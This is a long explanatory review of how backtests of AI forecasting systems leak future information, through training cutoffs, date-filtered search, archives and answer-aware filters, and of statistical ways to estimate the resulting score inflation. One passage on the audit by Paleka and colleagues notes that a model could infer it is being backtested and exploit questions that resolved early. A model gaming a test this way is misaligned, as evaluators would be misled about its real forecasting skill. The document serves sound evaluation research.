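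To measure the effect, they trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in the set and tested it on the later ones. They gave it no news and balanced the answers so guessing would be right half the time. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method scored 55% and 59%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%, it scored up to 80%. When Paleka and colleagues wrote new questions with a better model and better prompts, the method still scored 55%.

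Their rule that every possible answer must be verifiable by the time of scoring deals with early resolution. It does not help with the Detroit question, because either answer was verifiable by the end of November 2024. For that question, the researcher also has to ask whether anyone would plausibly have posed it at the forecast origin.

The rule further reduces an already short supply of questions. On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters, and many concerned users' private lives. Filtering by the number of forecasters removes many such questions, but also removes good ones that resolve quickly. The rule also limits a backtest to questions whose deadlines have already passed. For a recent model, those forecasts cover only weeks or a few months, and success at them may not carry over to forecasts over years.

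### Why a stated training cutoff is not a guarantee

All three backtests relied on the developer's stated cutoff to keep outcomes out of the model's weights. Developers do not always state one, and Halawi and colleagues list the cutoff for Mistral's models as "unknown". Alur and colleagues give o3's cutoff as October 2023 in one place and 31 May 2024 in another.

A model's stated training cutoff may also be too early if later training added newer material, such as users' ratings of its answers. Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of this in an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. They then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, to say that its cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date, 15 November.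 This is only suggestive, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. But it shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that its training data didn't cover an event, which also weakens the evidence from the 20-event quiz that Halawi and colleagues used.

A system prompt can include events from after the model's cutoff. According to a leaked copy cited by Paleka and colleagues, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app stated that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A researcher who tested the model's forecasting through the app would give it that fact.

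One precaution is to leave a few months between the model's stated cutoff and the earliest forecast origin. The release-date rule is stricter and allows only forecast origins after the model's release. The table shows both precautions applied to the tests with known dates.

| Test | Stated cutoff | Model released | Earliest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | April 2023 | November 2023 | June 2023 |
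| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | October 2023 or May 2024 | April 2025 | July 2024 |
| Alur and colleagues, MarketLiquid | October 2023 or May 2024 | April 2025 | January 2025 |
| Alur and colleagues, live test | October 2023 or May 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025 |

A three-month buffer would exclude the earliest questions that Halawi and colleagues used. ForecastBench would pass with one possible cutoff for o3, which leaves a gap of about nine months, but not with the other, which leaves about seven weeks. Only the live test fully satisfies the release-date rule.

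Adding a buffer after a model's stated cutoff keeps more questions than starting from its release date, but the researcher has to guess how long the buffer should be, and the method doesn't work for models without a stated cutoff. The release date works for any model with fixed weights, but no usable questions exist on the day a model comes out, when developers most want a score. Paleka and colleagues find that stated cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the two rules increasingly allow the same questions. If developers began updating their models' knowledge continuously, backtesting might become impossible.

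### Whether the results survive the criticism

The audit by Paleka and colleagues establishes that shortcuts existed, but models may not have used them, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that any published score was inflated. A model could exploit an early resolution through reasoning only if it inferred that the question might be part of a backtest. A developer could also accidentally train a system to exploit the pattern by tuning it on other resolved questions with the same bias.

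They also accept that rankings may still be valid even if the scores are too good, because every system in a comparison faces the same flawed questions. This holds only if all systems benefit equally, and Alur and colleagues found a case where they did not. When they tried different models in their system on MarketLiquid, OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120b scored 0.108, better than the market and every other model. They then found that 17% of its news queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and dismissed the result as illusory.

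The argument about rankings gives even less support to claims of human-level forecasting. Only the AI system can benefit from later articles, leaked training data or the knowledge that a question had already resolved, because the crowds and superforecasters made their predictions before the events.

By 2026 forecasting researchers still used backtests to develop their systems but generally did not accept them as proof that a system matched the best human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues presented their critique that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026), Hatch argued that enthusiasm went well beyond what anyone had measured, and recognised only ForecastBench's leaderboard as a comparison with superforecasters. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest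 in the answer.

The main dispute has since moved to live tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in 2026 that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the people and the current models answered different questions. The AIA Forecaster's backtest does not have this problem, because the system and the superforecasters answered the same questions.

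## Searching the web as it stood on a past date

The systems in those backtests all read recent news before they forecast, so the tester has to reproduce what the same search would have returned at the forecast origin. Most testers have used search engines' date filters or checked the date printed on each page. Either way, the forecaster reads the page as it stands today, and today's search engine determines which pages it gets.

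### Why a date filter lets later information through

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, put the problem in symbols. Let W_t be the web at the forecast origin t, W_T the web on the later date T when the test takes place, and S(Q, W) the pages a search engine returns when it runs the queries Q on the web W. The forecaster should get

S(Q, W_t)

but a date filter gives

{d in S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t},

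which means those of today's results that carry a date no later than t.

The two differ most obviously when a page's text has changed but its date has not. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices. The page keeps the same address and old date in the search index while its table grows every trading day, so a search limited to last year can still return this week's prices.

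*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes several other ways later information gets through. One question, posed in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter passed a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article whose list of related stories included one about a December 2023 launch. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023, so checking the dates printed on pages would not have caught it. Omissions can also reveal an answer, as with a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war, which settles a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

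A search engine's ranking can also reveal later events, even if every page it returns is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics near the top, including one on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The date became known for the attack on the US Capitol only in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic. They present these cases as strong hints rather than proof, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018. But the mechanism is plausible, and reading the pages one by one would not expose it, because the later information is in the selection of pages.

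Date filters also wrongly discard pages that were public by the cutoff date but carry no date themselves. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a date. Of those, 6.7% were dated later than the day they were collected, typically because a site had given a match preview the date of the match.

### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, then ran the queries through Google's "before:" filter and DuckDuckGo's date range, with the day the question opened as the cutoff. They fetched the current versions of about 100 pages per question from each search engine, for a total of 38,879 from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

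OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored every page from 0 to 4. Its input was the page's text, the question, the cutoff and the true answer.

- 0: nothing from after the cutoff, or nothing relevant
- 1: later information on the topic that does not help with the answer
- 2: a weak hint
- 3: a strong hint, or the answer to part of the question
- 4: the answer itself

A page that revealed the answer only by omission, like the Iran timeline, could score at most 3. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page that reached each level.

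| Worst page found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Score 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Score 3 or higher (major leakage) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Score 4 (the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained information from after the cutoff. The share was around 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 and 27% for those from 2025, which is consistent with old pages being updated over time.

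To check the judge, two people scored 134 of the pages. Their scores matched the model's on 76.1% of them, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were by a single step. For direct answers, the model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.82 out of 1. This is good agreement for single pages, but the table uses the highest score among about 100 pages per question, so false alarms add up. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one harmless page in a thousand, about 10% of questions with no leaked answer would appear to have one. The 41% and 55% may therefore be somewhat too high, though not by enough to make the date filter reliable.

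El Lahib and colleagues then asked the same model to forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that had opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. For each question, Google had returned at least one page that scored 4.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Score 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
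| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Leaky pages lowered the Brier score from 0.24 to just over 0.10, equivalent to a rise from 51 to 67 on the Brier Index. Pages that only hinted at the answer still helped, probably because they confirmed what more explicit pages stated.

The experiment shows that leaked pages can improve forecasts, but they would help less in a typical backtest. Every question in the experiment had a revealing page, and the model received the leaky pages on their own instead of mixed with dozens of harmless ones. The same model also picked the leaky pages and made the forecasts, so it was bound to recognise the clues in them.

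### The same search before and after the event

Tao and colleagues could make a more direct comparison because they had saved search results while the questions were open. From 14 September 2026, they sent queries about 150 prediction-market questions to four commercial search services every two days for two weeks. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated two queries from the last collection for each of 60 questions, this time with the services' own date filters on. They then had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the saved results and from the filtered ones.

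| Results | Questions with the answer all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The saved results cannot contain the outcome, so the 10% in the first row measures the judge's error. Most of it comes from false alarms and cases such as a film whose review score had already passed the threshold in the question. The other rows are far above 10%, and the gains with Tavily and Exa are statistically significant. Exa's filter removed results with late dates but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of what remained. Serper, which supplies Google's results, returned some pages dated after the cutoff despite the filter. The fourth service, Parallel, had no filter to exclude later pages.

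These searches took place only weeks after the cutoff, so the lower leakage that El Lahib and colleagues found for recent questions is not very reassuring. The difference probably comes from the subject matter, since 44 of the 60 questions were about sport and culture, and final scores appear online within hours of a match.

### Text stored as vintages

Researchers can store text in vintages, as economists do with data. Suppose an archive holds records of the form (u, x, c), where x is the text found at address u on capture date c. For a forecast origin v, the as-of lookup is

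A(u, v) = x, from the latest capture of u with c ≤ v.

Web archives have gaps that ALFRED's records don't, because a crawler visits a page only occasionally and the page may have changed between the last capture and the forecast origin. These gaps don't leak future information, since anything captured by v was public by v, but the forecaster may get a slightly stale version. Wikipedia comes closer to ALFRED because it keeps every revision with its exact time.

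The archive also needs a ranking that does not depend on later events. ForecastGym therefore saves the search results as each service returned them. A tester can replay these results to any later model, but that model is limited to the queries that another model wrote in September 2026.

The saved results also show that a single search covers little of the information set. For a given question and day, only one of the four search services returned about four in five of the addresses. Two genuine records of the web on the same day may therefore barely overlap, whereas two vintages of the same economic series agree on most of their figures. Switching services changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043 in the replays, while the four models that Tao and colleagues compared on identical results were only 0.027 apart. A score from a test with search therefore reflects both the model and the search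 service.

FutureSearch stores whole pages instead. It introduced the method in *Bench to the Future* (2025) and extended it in a second version, BTF-2. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes BTF-2, which has 1,417 yes-or-no questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. While the questions were open, FutureSearch saved an average of about 10,100 pages for each, with about 8.7 million different pages in all. An AI agent can search and open these saved pages as if it were online.

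The best single agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.143, 0.151 and 0.165. Since 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes, a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.198. Liptay and colleagues also tested the models with a fixed set of research summaries instead of the search tool. Gemini then came first with 0.141 and Claude's score worsened to 0.153, so part of Claude's lead came from the way it searched.

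Saving the pages in advance keeps future information out of their text but not out of the search ranking, although FutureSearch states that this guarantees no leaks from the future. The search tool sends each query to the current version of Google and then drops every result that is not in the store. Pages that later events made prominent can therefore still rank near the top, a weakness that the tool's developers acknowledge. FutureSearch had listed the choice of results among its reasons for distrusting Google's date filter. Nobody has measured the effect in BTF-2. It is probably much smaller than the effect of a page that states the answer, but it would tend to help every agent that searches.

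Stored pages also cannot stop a model from using outcomes it learned in training. Liptay and colleagues excluded the newer Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, after finding that it knew some of the outcomes. Testing newer models requires new questions, and FutureSearch has to start saving pages for those questions before anyone knows the results.

*FutureSim* (2026) uses a general news archive of 7.36 million articles instead of a separate crawl for each question. The agent can search about 7.12 million of them from the start, and the other 244,000 or so become available day by day over 88 simulated days. Part of the search relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. A model trained after the pandemic might place "Wuhan" close to "virus", which would bring back the ranking problem. Paleka and colleagues suggest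 using embedding models older than the test period. *FutureSim* appears to do so, because its embeddings come from Qwen3, a model family from 2025, and the simulated days seem to fall in early 2026. The same embeddings would not offer this protection in a replay of 2023.

### Building a past web after the fact

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, which can create a test for a past date without advance planning. Its first set has 287 questions with a forecast origin of 1 July 2026, covering nine fields from finance to weather. Language-model agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 come from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecaster can use two sources.

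One offline archive holds about 20.1 million English news pages captured between September 2025 and the forecast origin. Common Crawl, a non-profit, collects these pages continuously, regardless of what questions a tester may later ask. The archive also has 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last revision before 1 July.

Its search tool uses BM25, a formula that ranks pages by how often they contain the query's words, giving rare words more weight. In simplified form, a word's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose one page in 100,000 mentions Wuhan in a collection that ends before the pandemic, and one in 100 does in a collection that also includes later pages. The word's weight would be 11.5 in the first collection and 4.6 in the second, so the same query could bring different old pages to the top. Wang and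 colleagues avoid this effect by counting words only in documents from before the forecast origin.

The other source is the live web. FABench runs a Google search with a date filter, but only to find candidate pages. It fetches the current version of each page, blocks prediction-market sites, and replaces any Wikipedia article with the July version. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then reviews every other page. The model receives the text and the forecast origin, but not the question or the answer. It first removes menus, advertisements and lists of related stories, then decides whether the remaining text could have been public before 1 July. A forecast published in June passes, even if it later proved correct. FABench withholds from the forecaster any page that contains later information or whose timing remains unclear. It also withholds Google's titles and snippets, because Google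 generates them when the search is run.

In the runs that used only the screened web, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. Wang and colleagues tested the reviewer's consistency by having the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort. The two decisions matched for 95.7% of the pages, and the first review passed only 14 pages that the second found to contain later information. This shows that the reviewer is consistent, but not that it is accurate, because a model can overlook the same clue twice. A sample labelled by people, as in the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo, would be stronger evidence of accuracy.

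The table gives the Brier Index for eight models, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
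| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

Every model did better with search, by an average of 3.4 points when it had both sources. The archive alone provided about four fifths of that gain, and its text cannot postdate 1 July, so leaks of later information do not explain most of the improvement. But the gain may depend on the date or the set-up. In an earlier run with 232 questions posed as of 1 March 2026 and fewer searches allowed, two of three models did slightly worse with the archive than without it.

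All eight models did better with the screened web than with the archive, by an average of 0.9 point on the questions they all answered. Wang and colleagues infer that leaks the reviewer missed account for at most this small lead, since the web also has legitimate pages that the archive lacks. The inference is reasonable, but the lead is not a strict upper limit on the effect of leaks. If the web search missed useful articles that the archive had, leaked pages could have offset that loss, and their effect would then be larger than the lead.

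On the 54 questions with a comparable Polymarket contract, six of the eight models came within 3 points of the market price when they had both sources, some above it and some below. These markets were a modest standard, because half of the 33 contracts taken directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 in total trading. In ForecastGym's replays, all the models trailed the market. At the last collection, the market had a Brier score of 0.176 and the models scored 0.217 or worse, except for a later model that scored 0.208.

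Wang and colleagues admit that FABench's first set of questions does not fully follow its design. The agents that wrote the questions on geopolitics, sport, culture and weather, and some of those on health, searched the open web, where they could see the outcomes. Based on the published counts, these agents wrote roughly 20% to 27% of the questions. Fixed rules for thresholds, such as comparing a film's opening with its predecessor's, limited the effect of this, but an agent could still have picked an event because of how it turned out. People also made the final choice of Polymarket questions.

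The published details point to two further problems. Some questions had deadlines as late as 184 days after 1 July, but every question in the set had resolved by 17 September, so those with later deadlines must have resolved early. Paleka and colleagues found the same selection flaw in older benchmarks. The second problem is that the 684 Wikipedia articles cover the people and topics named in the questions and their sources. Every revision predates July, but for the questions written with outcomes visible, someone may have chosen the articles knowing what happened later. Diebold and Rudebusch had the same worry about the choice of components for the leading index.

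### A filter that knows the answer

The Agentic Time Machine also screens the live web, but its filter is given the question and the true answer. The filter removes any search result or page whose text contains a date after the cutoff, or states or strongly implies the answer. On 61 resolved questions from the benchmark FutureX, five models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted search and between 23 and 35 with the filter. One question was about the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026. GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure of $249.41 in all three attempts without the filter, but its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40 with it.

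Knowing the answer helps the filter recognise leaks, but also leads it to remove legitimate predictions that turned out to be right. One question was whether the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for the Best Picture Oscar. Two days before the announcement, the trade paper *Variety* published a list of predicted nominees that included the film. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied the correct answer. If *Bugonia* had not been nominated, the filter would probably have allowed the same article.

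The forecaster then sees evidence that leans away from the truth. Suppose a share s of the predictions published before an event point to the true outcome, and the filter removes a fraction a of them while leaving the wrong ones in place. The share of the remaining predictions that point the right way is

s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)].

If 70% of predictions were right and the filter removes half of the correct ones, only 54% of those left are right. This makes the questions look harder than they were, and tuning a system on this evidence may train it to discount expert consensus. A blocked page can also reveal information, because an agent that tries to open it sees a notice that access is restricted and might infer why. FABench returns the same error for withheld pages as for unavailable ones.

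Agentic Time Machine argues for blocking articles when in doubt, because after a single leaked answer the agent no longer has to forecast, while a lost article usually has substitutes. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions in other trade papers. The argument is less convincing for questions with only one or two good sources.

They also checked their filter more directly than Wang and colleagues checked theirs, using 150 searches and 150 page visits labelled without knowledge of the filter's decisions. It missed 2 of 26 leaks in the search results and none of 41 in the pages. One of the missed results had a publication date of April 2019, but its snippet gave the answer by naming *Hoppers* as the top film at the American box office in mid-March 2026. The filter also blocked 14 safe pages among the 55 it blocked in total, so part of the fall in scores must come from lost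 evidence and not just the removal of leaks.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* reports a correlation of 0.92 between filtered backtest scores and live scores on FutureX. This is encouraging, but the correlation is based on 11 points from only five forecasting methods, and repeated runs of the same method are compared with the same live score.

Hiding the answer from the filter removes one source of bias, but Paleka and colleagues point out another that remains. Suppose an article confidently predicted that a central bank would hold interest rates, and its publisher later added that the bank had raised them. A forecaster at the time might have been misled by the prediction. Any filter that checks today's text, including FABench's, will withhold the whole article, so the forecaster being tested will look more accurate than it would have been at the time.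 Only a copy saved before the update can restore the misleading version.

### Coverage, cost and repeatability

No method gives an agent the whole web of a past date in a form that another researcher can reproduce exactly.

| Method | What the forecaster can reach | Same results on a repeat run |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastGym | Results of queries written in advance | Yes |
| BTF-2 | About 10,100 stored pages per question | Same pages, but the ranking can change |
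| FABench, archive | 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles | Yes |
| FABench, screened web | The live web, minus withheld pages | No |
| Agentic Time Machine | The live web, minus blocked pages | No |

The searches for ForecastGym's first set cost about $130. Reviewing web pages for all of FABench's runs cost about $1,200, and the system saves each decision, so there is no further charge when a later model finds the same page. Running one agent on BTF-2 costs $0.15 to $0.50 per question, or roughly $200 to $700 for the full set. For methods that save pages in advance, the wait is a bigger obstacle than money, because a question can't be added later if nobody collected evidence for it in time. Outside researchers also have to ask FutureSearch for access to its search tool, whereas Wang and colleagues plan to publish the code and lists needed to rebuild their archive.

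Live web screening is more useful for some subjects than others. On FABench's technology, health and culture questions, the average gain from search was between 1.7 and 3.5 points with the archive and between 4.0 and 6.3 when the agents could also use the screened web. The decisive pages for these questions often belong to companies, regulators or the film industry, and a news archive may not have them. On finance and economics questions, the gain was between about 2.7 and 4.5 points with or without the screened web, probably because newspapers cover scheduled releases closely. A backtest of the question about GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 could therefore leave out the live web and combine news captured by 15 September with that day's data vintage. Another researcher could then repeat the test and get the same evidence.

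## Measuring how much leakage inflates a backtest score

Stored articles and data vintages control what a backtest supplies to a model, but the model may still have learned the outcomes during training. A researcher who cannot rule this out needs to know how much it improved the score. Zhang and Stadie call this improvement inflation. For questions that resolved before the model's training cutoff, it is the average Brier score the model would have had using only legitimate information, minus the lower, and therefore better, score it actually got. Adding the inflation to the actual score would give a corrected score.

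### Scores before and after the cutoff

Testers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved later. If the model did better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it remembered some of the answers.

Zhang and Stadie ran this comparison on questions whose answers the models should not have seen in training. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 on resolved questions from the ForecastBench archive. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, split them into an earlier and a later half, and compared the model's Brier score with the crowd forecast's in each half. Four of the five models did better relative to the crowd in the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and all four differences were statistically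 significant. A tester who had wrongly placed the cutoff between the two halves would have concluded that leakage had inflated all four models' earlier scores.

They attribute the gaps to recency, since the later questions were further from each model's cutoff. When they tested all five models on the same short period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

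They also treat this second result as support for the stated cutoffs, but it is weak evidence. GPT-5 has a stated cutoff of September 2024 and came out in 2025. If later rounds of training had added newer material, the benefit would have appeared on questions from late 2024 and 2025, which the shared period leaves out. Under the stricter release-date rule, some of the questions might not have been clean.

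The check can also mislead because the drop in scores after a cutoff depends heavily on how the tester writes the questions, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time*. Questions that a language model wrote could show a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) add in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* that one period may be harder to predict than another.

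### Why scores cannot separate recency from leakage

A backtest score combines skill, recency and leakage. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Remembered answers could account for the whole gap if the model would have scored 0.20 on both sets without leakage. But it might also have scored 0.15 on the earlier questions without leakage because it knew that period better. Equal scores wouldn't rule out leakage either, since the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

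Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of such data can determine how much leakage inflates the score. Let m be the observed average Brier score before the cutoff, h the score that legitimate information alone would have produced, and L = h − m the inflation. The proof has four steps.

1. After the cutoff there is nothing to leak, so the observed score is the honest one.
2. Before the cutoff, the test shows m but neither h nor L.
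3. Choose any number t from 0 to 1 and suppose that h = m + t(1 − m). This lies between m and 1, so it is a possible Brier score. It makes the inflation L = t(1 − m), which is never negative.
4. Whatever t is, h − L equals m. Every choice of t therefore fits the same forecasts, outcomes and scores.

The inflation can be anything from zero to 1 − m, or from zero to 0.85 in the example. Adding more questions would make the estimate of m more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Scores from after the cutoff don't narrow it either, because the data don't determine how performance without leakage should change over time.

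The top of the range is absurd, since it assumes that a model without leaked information would have been completely wrong every time. Assuming instead that the model would have done no worse than a constant forecast of 50% narrows the range to between zero and 0.10. But that assumption doesn't come from the scores, and the proof shows that the scores alone are never enough. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single answers, without treating recency as a separate cause.

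### The value of a partial memory

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial recall with a weight w between 0 and 1. If f₀ is the honest forecast and o the outcome, the model's actual forecast is

f = (1 − w)f₀ + w × o.

Subtracting o from both sides gives f − o = (1 − w)(f₀ − o), so recall shrinks the error by the factor 1 − w. If b₀ = (f₀ − o)² is the honest Brier score on the question, the actual score is (1 − w)²b₀, and the saving is

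b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w).

If a forecast made without leakage gives a probability of 0.4 to an event that happens, its score b₀ is 0.36. Leakage with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 0.7 and lowers the score to 0.09. This reduction of 0.27 is three quarters of what perfect recall of the answer would produce. The share is 51% with w = 0.3 and 19% with w = 0.1.

How much leakage lowers the score also depends on how wrong the honest forecast was. If the model would have given 90% to an event that happened, b₀ is 0.01, and even perfect recall can lower the score by only 0.01. On the question about growth above 4% in the third quarter of 2026, scored against the November estimate, an honest forecast of 30% has b₀ = 0.49, and half-recall would lower the score by 0.37. Leakage therefore lowers scores most on surprising outcomes that the training text covered well.

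For this reason, an average contamination rate is a poor guide to how much leakage changes a score. If a model answers ten questions with the same b₀, recalling one perfectly and the others not at all, leakage lowers its total score to 10% below the honest total. If it recalls each with w = 0.1, the average weight is the same but the reduction is 19%.

The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast closer to the truth, but this may not be true if the model remembers a mistaken early report. The extra reward for partial recall comes from squaring the error. For a programming problem that a model either solves or fails, the gain is w(1 − p₀), where p₀ is its chance of success without recall, so half-recall gives half the benefit of full recall.

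### A jump at the training cutoff

The first of two remedies that Zhang and Stadie propose is *regression discontinuity*, a method economists use when a rule changes abruptly at a known threshold. It assumes that honest performance changes smoothly as questions move past the cutoff, while memory of outcomes stops there. Any sudden worsening of the average Brier score at the cutoff then measures leakage:

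J = score just after the cutoff − score just before it.

On its own, J applies only to questions close to the cutoff. To correct the whole backtest, the researcher has to fit a curve to the scores after the cutoff and extend it backwards to guess how the model would have scored on earlier questions without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with known release dates. For one version of GPT-4o, the implied correction ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points, depending on the shape of the curve and how much post-cutoff data they used.

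The jump itself was clearer. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points higher before its October 2023 cutoff than after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher before its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested. These are useful checks because earlier work had already documented contamination in problems from that period.

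The method can still miss leakage. The training data may contain little text about an event that happened days before the cutoff. Text from before the cutoff may also make the result of an election a week later nearly certain, which improves scores on questions that resolve after the cutoff. Both effects shrink the jump in scores at the cutoff. A stated cutoff that is wrong by a month or two makes the jump even harder to detect.

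### A clean model for comparison

The other remedy, *difference-in-differences*, uses a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. If both models' scores would have changed by the same amount between the earlier and later questions without leakage, the second model's change measures the effect of recency, and the rest of the first model's change is due to leakage.

Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.21 and 0.25 on the same questions. The tested model's score worsened by 0.06 and the clean model's by 0.04, so the estimated inflation is 0.02 and the corrected score for the earlier questions is 0.16. The clean model can be less accurate overall, because the estimate uses only the change in each model's score.

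The assumption that both models' scores would change equally without leakage is hard to satisfy. A weak model may contain so little information about any period that its scores hardly change, and the comparison will then count the better model's benefit from recency as leakage. For example, Zhang and Stadie estimated an inflation of 0.020 for Qwen3.5-35B by comparing it with GPT-5. They had chosen GPT-5 before looking at the results, because the two models had similar patterns of scores on recent questions. With the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison, the estimate rose to 0.055, although neither figure was statistically significant. If the clean model instead benefits more from recency than the model under test, the method underestimates leakage.

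Researchers can partly check the assumption on questions that are new to both models, where the gap between the models should stay constant. The comparison with GPT-5 failed this check because Qwen3.5's advantage shrank by about 0.015 a month. If the same trend held in the earlier period, it would have made leakage look larger than it was, so the trend cannot explain why the test found no leakage.

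### Twin models with planted outcomes

Nobody knows how much future information has leaked into a commercial model, so Zhang and Stadie built two models with known leakage. They gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B the same additional training on about 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in invented news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026. One copy read documents that stated the outcomes, and the other read versions that gave the same background without the outcomes.

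The experiment used 988 questions that the original model did not already answer correctly with confidence, and randomly assigned each one 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of a document. The version of the model exposed to the outcomes scored better on questions with more copies. Its advantage was about 0.01 after one copy, about 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64. On questions with no planted document, the difference was −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

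The partial-recall formula predicted the pattern reasonably well. At 64 copies, the advantage rose from 0.010 on the fifth of questions that were easiest for the clean copy to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's prediction fell within the confidence interval in seven of ten comparisons. Its largest errors were on the hardest questions, where it overstated the advantage because the model made less use of what it had read. A correction based on the formula would therefore be too large for those questions.

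The test at the cutoff also detected the leakage, but it overstated the size. The copy with planted outcomes had a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy, and there was no sign of leakage at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. But the true inflation, measured question by question, averaged only 0.024, so a researcher who added the whole jump back to the score would be adding about twice the right amount. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so the model learned to lean towards No on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, where most answers were No, but it worsened the later forecasts and so increased the jump.

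The ordinary before-and-after comparison also correctly distinguished the two copies, with a gap of 0.053 for the one with planted outcomes and 0.001 for the clean one. Recency did not mimic leakage in this experiment, though it can. The planted documents were more concentrated than ordinary training text, and the experiment used only one base model and trained only a small set of added weights.

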